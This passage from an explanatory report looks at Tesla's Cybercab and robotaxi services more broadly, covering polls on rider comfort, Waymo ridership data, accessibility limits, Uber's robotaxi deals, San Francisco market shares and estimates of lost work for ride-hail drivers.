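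Tesla is selling the car for personal use, but only within the zones it sets. This seems to be how Tesla gets around Dow's objection that buyers could not use the car at all, since Tesla did not expect to release unsupervised driving to customers until mid-2027. The car might suit someone who rarely leaves Austin, but it could not replace an ordinary car for a family or anyone who takes long trips.

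As of 3 December, Tesla was not quite ready to hand over the first cars. Levin reported that Musk told shareholders Tesla would sell "a few" that month, and that the software that owners need to rescue a stuck car should arrive in "like a week or two". Musk expected wider sales in 2027.

Hogan, in *'End Of The Year': Tesla Says Cybercab Customer Deliveries Will Begin Soon*, described the first Cybercab buyers as more or less beta testers. Moravy said Tesla would start small to learn how delivery, ownership and fleet management work when customers have the cars. Musk expects Tesla to keep most Cybercabs for its own service and to sell its other models to people who want to own a car.

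Owners can't yet earn money by adding a Cybercab to the Robotaxi network, and Musk gave no date for allowing this. When a shareholder asked about owning one, he warned that "the taxi life is a hard life", because passengers sometimes do unpleasant things in the cars. Tesla can send a dirty taxi to a depot and replace it with another, but an owner with one car would have to clean it before driving to work. A share of the fares might make that worthwhile, but Tesla has not said what the share would be. Tesla will have to pay for nearly all of its taxis itself for at least the next few months.

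## Riders, Uber and people who drive for a living

Tesla's taxis can't pay for themselves without riders, and most Americans say they would not be comfortable in a driverless car. When Pew Research Center (2026) asked 5,119 adults in February 2026 how comfortable they would be riding in one, 7% said extremely or very comfortable, 16% said somewhat comfortable, and 71% said not too or not at all comfortable. Yet Waymo gives more than half a million paid rides a week, so a company can evidently build a large business without winning over most of the public.

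### What people tell pollsters

Other pollsters have asked the question differently. Marist Poll's *Self-Driving Taxis, October 2025* (2025) and YouGov (2026) asked whether people would be willing to try a driverless ride, and an earlier YouGov poll made people choose between a driverless taxi and one with a driver. *America meets the self-driving car*, by Batur and Pendyala, reported how many people would feel comfortable riding alone.

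| Poll | Date | People asked | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marist Poll | July 2025 | 1,542 | How likely to try "a self-driving taxi service such as Waymo" | 56% not very or not at all likely |
| YouGov | August 2025 | 1,002 | Which taxi to take if cost and convenience were equal | 78% human driver, 9% driverless |
| Pew Research Center | February 2026 | 5,119 | How comfortable riding in a driverless car | 71% not too or not at all |
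| Batur and Pendyala | February to March 2026 | 8,567 | How comfortable riding alone in one | 25% somewhat or very |
| YouGov | May 2026 | 1,112 | Whether they would "personally want to ride in a driverless car" | 55% probably or definitely not |

The survey questions differ too much to show a trend, but roughly a quarter to a third of Americans seem open to riding in a driverless car. That may be enough to support a driverless service, since most people don't use ordinary ride-hailing either. USC Schaeffer's *Rise of the Machines* (2026) surveyed 1,280 residents of Los Angeles County and found that only 28% had used Uber or Lyft in the past year.

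Tesla plans to sell Cybercabs, and Gallup has polled Americans on whether they would own a driverless car. In October 2025, 19% said they would own or lease one if the technology became widely available in the next 20 years, the same share as in 2018 (James, *More Americans See Driverless Car Future; Few Show Interest*). Over the same period, the share who thought roads would be safest with only driverless cars fell from 18% to 13%.

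In YouGov's May poll, 65% thought a car driven by an average person was currently safer to ride in, and 7% chose a driverless car. Crash records suggest that Waymo's driverless taxis are safer on city streets than cars driven by an average person.

Three in four people in Batur and Pendyala's survey wanted to be able to take manual control if something went wrong, and those who had already ridden in a driverless car wanted this just as much. The Cybercab has no steering wheel, so it can't offer that. But Waymo's passengers ride even though they aren't allowed to drive, so the missing wheel may put off fewer customers than the survey suggests. Musk's unpopularity is another problem, specific to Tesla. Condon cited a January Pew poll in which nearly six in ten adults viewed him unfavourably.

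### What people do where the taxis run

Bishop (2026) reported in *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car* that 40% of people who had ridden in a driverless car would be extremely or very comfortable riding in one, compared with 5% of everyone else. Some of that gap must come from nervous people refusing to ride.

Comparing cities avoids part of this problem, because residents don't choose where Waymo opens. In *Americans Are Warming Up To Robotaxis*, Kothari described a survey of more than 3,000 people. In Waymo's service areas, 52% of respondents thought robotaxis should be legal, compared with 34% elsewhere. Seeing the cars may have changed people's minds, or Waymo may have picked cities that already liked new technology.

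San Francisco has had self-driving cars for years. In a San Francisco Chronicle poll of 1,077 registered voters, carried by Mass Transit, 42% considered the cars a good thing, 18% reacted negatively and 39% had mixed feelings. The poll came after power cuts the previous December had left hundreds of Waymos stuck in intersections.

Waymo's weekly rides rose from 250,000 in April 2025 to 500,000 less than a year later, according to InsideEVs' *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year*. But Waymo also expanded from three cities at the start of 2025 to ten, so the total doesn't show how many customers came back.

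Receipts are better evidence of that. The research firm YipitData followed 268 established Uber riders in Los Angeles, Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area who first used Waymo's own app in the second half of 2025. YipitData's *Uber Riders Who Adopted Waymo Grew Total Rideshare Trips 11.0%* (2026) compared their rides in the first six months of 2025 and of 2026:

| Average rides per person in six months | 2025 | 2026 |
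|---|---|---|
| Uber | 18.6 | 16.0 |
| Lyft and Waymo together | 4.2 | 9.3 |
| Total | 22.8 | 25.3 |

The split for 2026 follows from YipitData's totals and its finding that these riders' Uber trips fell by 13.8%. None of them had used Waymo's app in the first period, so unless they also started using Lyft more, they took at least five Waymo rides each in the second period, or nearly one a month. Many clearly went back after their first ride. But they were unusually heavy Uber users, and occasional riders might not return as often.

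Some passengers have a reason to prefer a taxi with no driver. In the Los Angeles survey, 21% of women rated driverless services safe or very safe from harassment and crime, compared with 13% for Uber and Lyft. Men saw little difference. A Cybercab should share this advantage with a Waymo.

### Wheelchairs, groups and children

The Cybercab is a poor fit for many disabled passengers. Tesla's rider guide allows a small folded wheelchair in the trunk, so someone who can move from the chair to the seat may be able to ride. But the passenger or a companion has to fold the chair and lift it in, because there is no driver to help. Someone who has to stay in the wheelchair needs a ramp and clear floor space, which a low two-seat coupé cannot provide.

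A Model Y can carry a group of three or four, but not a passenger who can't leave a wheelchair. The larger Robovan that Tesla plans might have room for a wheelchair. Until Tesla has a suitable vehicle, these passengers will depend on other services, and they could be worse off if robotaxis take so much business that fewer people drive adapted vans.

Families with young children can't use the Cybercab either, since Tesla bars anyone under 13. Older children travelling alone might be a good market, but most parents are against it. In the survey Kothari described, 30% of parents in Waymo's areas and 12% elsewhere would let their children ride in a robotaxi. California's regulators have also barred Waymo from carrying unaccompanied minors.

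The Cybercab has only two seats, which makes it harder to cut fares by picking up several strangers along a route, but few people seem to want shared rides anyway. Only 16% of respondents to Batur and Pendyala's survey were comfortable sharing a driverless ride with strangers.

### Uber as Waymo's partner

Lowe's headline in T3 suggested that the Cybercab raises questions for Uber. Gridwise, which tracks drivers' earnings, put Uber's median price at $18.01 a trip in the second quarter of 2026, up 10.3% in a year. Uber's average fee, the part of the price it keeps, was $5.30, up 14%. When someone books a robotaxi through its owner's app instead, Uber loses that fee.

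Driverless taxis can also cost riders less than Uber at the same fare, because there is no driver to tip. A passenger who usually tips 15% on an $18 ride saves $2.70, which is more than the $1.90 or so a ride that Tesla's cheaper car might save over Waymo's. In YouGov's May poll, 45% of people named the lack of tipping as an advantage of driverless taxis, the most of any option listed, while 20% named lower cost.

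Waymo and Uber are partners in Austin and Atlanta, where passengers book Waymo's cars through Uber. Passengers pay nothing extra for a Waymo, according to Sacra's *Waymo leverages Uber Lyft demand*. Sherwood News describes Uber's access to the cars in these cities as exclusive.

The financial site Fintool put Waymo's share of Uber's Austin rides at roughly 20%, around the time Waymo expanded to ten cities in early 2026. That number is uncertain without better data. If it is about right, Uber can benefit from driverless cars while its drivers lose work, because Uber still handles the booking when a Waymo takes a trip that a person would have driven.

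Waymo has a different arrangement with Lyft in Nashville. Sacra reports that Lyft's fleet subsidiary, Flexdrive, is to help with maintenance and depots, and that rides will be available first through Waymo's app and later through Lyft's. Lyft would earn money from looking after the cars as well as from finding passengers, but Waymo could keep the customers who started with its app.

### Uber's own supply of robotaxis

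Uber is also paying other companies to build robotaxis for it. Its largest deal with firm details is with Lucid, which makes luxury electric cars, and Nuro, which makes self-driving systems. *Houston, We Have a Robotaxi* (Gil, 2026) reported that they planned at least 35,000 vehicles, up from 20,000 in the original agreement, and that Uber had invested a total of $500 million in Lucid. The first model, the Lucid Gravity SUV, combines cameras with lidar and radar, as Waymo's taxis do.

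In June 2026 the partners had nearly 100 test vehicles and had not begun producing the robotaxi. They planned to open in the San Francisco Bay Area by the end of the year and in Houston by mid-2027. The Houston depot will have 40 fast chargers and 15 maintenance bays. Uber has also agreed to deploy up to 50,000 robotaxis with the carmaker Rivian by 2031 and is exploring another service with Stellantis and Wayve.

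These deals make Uber less dependent on Waymo, but they also expose it to the cost of idle cars, an expense its drivers have always covered. If Uber funds a fleet and a depot, it has a reason to keep the robotaxis busy and leave the quieter hours and longer pickups to human drivers.

Uber gets nothing comparable from Tesla, which takes bookings through its own app. If Tesla had enough cars to answer most requests in a city, Uber would be left with groups that can't get a Model Y, trips outside the service area and whatever demand remained at busy times. Uber would still need enough drivers to serve those trips quickly, and drivers might not stay for the work that was left.

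Tesla is a long way from having that many cars. YipitData's receipts also suggest that customers don't simply swap one app for another. People who started using Waymo still took 16 rides each with Uber in six months, more than they took with Waymo and Lyft combined. Their Uber trips fell by 13.8%, only slightly more than the 13.2% drop among similar riders who never used Waymo.

This comparison is encouraging for Uber but not conclusive. People who start using Waymo may have been about to need more taxis anyway, perhaps after selling a car, and their Uber trips might have risen without Waymo. YipitData presents the result as an association. It also excluded Waymo rides booked through Uber, so the comparison cannot show how the partnership in Austin is working.

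### Market shares in San Francisco

Waymo's effect on Uber and Lyft is easiest to measure in San Francisco, but the estimates depend heavily on what analysts count. Donnelly's *Waymo and Lyft now have the same market share in San Francisco* (2025) gave shares of rides that began and ended inside Waymo's service area. Earnest Analytics' *Waymo is officially taking share from Uber in 2025* (2025) used card spending on ride-hailing in the city. The Star's *Waymo leads autonomous taxi race in the US* (2025) reported a later figure from YipitData.

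| Date | Uber | Lyft | Waymo | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | 66% | 34% | just launching | Donnelly |
| End of 2024 | 55% | 22% | about 22% | Donnelly |
| Early January 2025 | under 55% | 31% | over 14% | Earnest Analytics |
| Published June 2025 | still first | below Waymo | 27% | The Star |

The two estimates of Waymo's share around the turn of 2025 are only weeks apart, but one is one and a half times the other. The higher estimate leaves out trips to the airport and other places Waymo didn't serve, which makes its share look larger, so the lower one is a better guide to the whole market at that time. The higher one shows what share Waymo can win on the streets where it competes.

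Uber's share of rides in Waymo's area fell from 66% to 55% between August 2023 and the end of 2024, but Uber didn't necessarily lose rides. If the total number of rides there grew by 20% over that period, Uber would have kept as many as before. Lyft would have needed 55% growth to keep the same number, so it is much more likely to have lost rides.

All of these figures are more than a year old and measure Waymo's effect. The Cybercab is too new to have shown any effect on Uber. JPMorgan analysts quoted by Sherwood News forecast that Waymo would have 7% of the American ride-share market by 2030, which they said "could still be conservative".

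### Fewer trips for each driver

Robotaxis can make ride-hailing more popular and still leave drivers with less work. Suppose 2,500 drivers in a city give 100,000 rides a week, or 40 each. Robotaxis then arrive with lower fares, total rides rise by 20% to 120,000, and robotaxis provide 35,000 of them. That leaves the drivers with 85,000 rides, or 34 each. At $15.78 a trip, the average gross pay that Gridwise reports for the second quarter of 2026, each driver's weekly pay falls from $631 to $537, before fuel and other costs.

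If total rides grow by a fraction g and robotaxis take a share s of them, the rides left for drivers change by a factor of

(1 + g) × (1 − s)

In the example, this is 1.2 × 0.71 = 0.85, a fall of 15%. Drivers as a group are better off only if lower fares attract more new rides than the robotaxis carry.

If 375 of the drivers then quit, the remaining 2,125 would each have 40 rides a week again. Average earnings would look the same as before the robotaxis came, although 15% of the drivers had lost the work. A study that surveyed only current drivers would therefore miss much of the harm.

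Pay per trip has a similar weakness. Gridwise's average has been rising, but it doesn't measure how long drivers wait between trips. A driver who went from two trips an hour at $14 to 1.7 at $15.78 would earn about $1.20 an hour less. The average can also rise because people are taking more premium rides. And because it isn't limited to the few cities with robotaxis, it could easily hide a fall in San Francisco or Phoenix.

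Underscore SF reported that Uber and Lyft drivers in San Francisco complained of massive declines in ride requests and blamed Waymo. It also noted that more people in the region had started driving for work during and after the pandemic, which would leave each driver with fewer trips even without Waymo.

The market shares suggest that the drivers are at least partly right. By the end of 2024, Uber and Lyft had about 77% of the rides inside Waymo's area, so the total number of rides would have had to grow by 30% in 16 months for human drivers to keep as many as before. That is possible, because a new kind of taxi attracts tourists and curious locals, but it is a lot for a mature market. If the number of drivers also rose, the total would have had to grow even more for each driver to keep as many rides.

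A convincing study would follow the same drivers, including those who quit, from before robotaxis arrived to after. It would record their hours as well as their trips and compare them with drivers in similar cities that had no robotaxis. Without such a study, the size of the loss remains uncertain, and the biggest gap in the evidence is on hourly earnings.

Robotaxis create some jobs too, in cleaning, charging, repairs and remote assistance. But a depot may be far from where a driver lives, and its shifts offer less of the flexibility that drew many people to ride-hailing.

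### Unions and human operators

The Chronicle reports that unions representing ride-hail drivers do much of the lobbying in San Francisco for tighter limits on Waymo and its competitors. Many people share the unions' concern about jobs. In YouGov's May poll, 59% named job losses as a disadvantage of driverless taxis, the same share that named technical malfunctions. Just over half opposed allowing the taxis in their city or town, and 31% were in favour.

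Jeffrey Tumlin, San Francisco's former transportation chief, raised another argument for limits, which is that driverless taxis add traffic by driving around empty part of the time. More traffic creates the conditions for more crashes, even if the taxis don't cause them. This supports limiting empty miles or charging for them, but not requiring human drivers.

The best argument against banning or strictly limiting driverless cars is safety. If Waymo's cars injure far fewer people than average drivers do, keeping them off the road to protect jobs would mean accepting avoidable injuries. Brad Templeton, a consultant on self-driving cars, compared today's worries to the old fear of elevators, which also once had human operators. The comparison fits passengers' fears better than drivers' loss of income, because passengers getting used to riding alone did not help the elevator operators who lost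 their jobs.

The Teamsters union backed two California bills that would have required a trained person aboard heavy driverless vehicles, such as trucks, but not taxis. The legislature passed them in 2023 and 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed both, pointing to the state's existing regulation of driverless vehicles.

Texas, where Tesla has most of its Cybercabs, is less likely to require an operator in every taxi, though Ardary (2026) reported in *Poll* that Texans want stronger safety standards and more accountability from the companies. Such a rule would bring back the cost of a driver for Waymo, but its cars could still carry passengers in the other seats. In a Cybercab, the operator would take one of the two seats and have no steering wheel or pedals to use.
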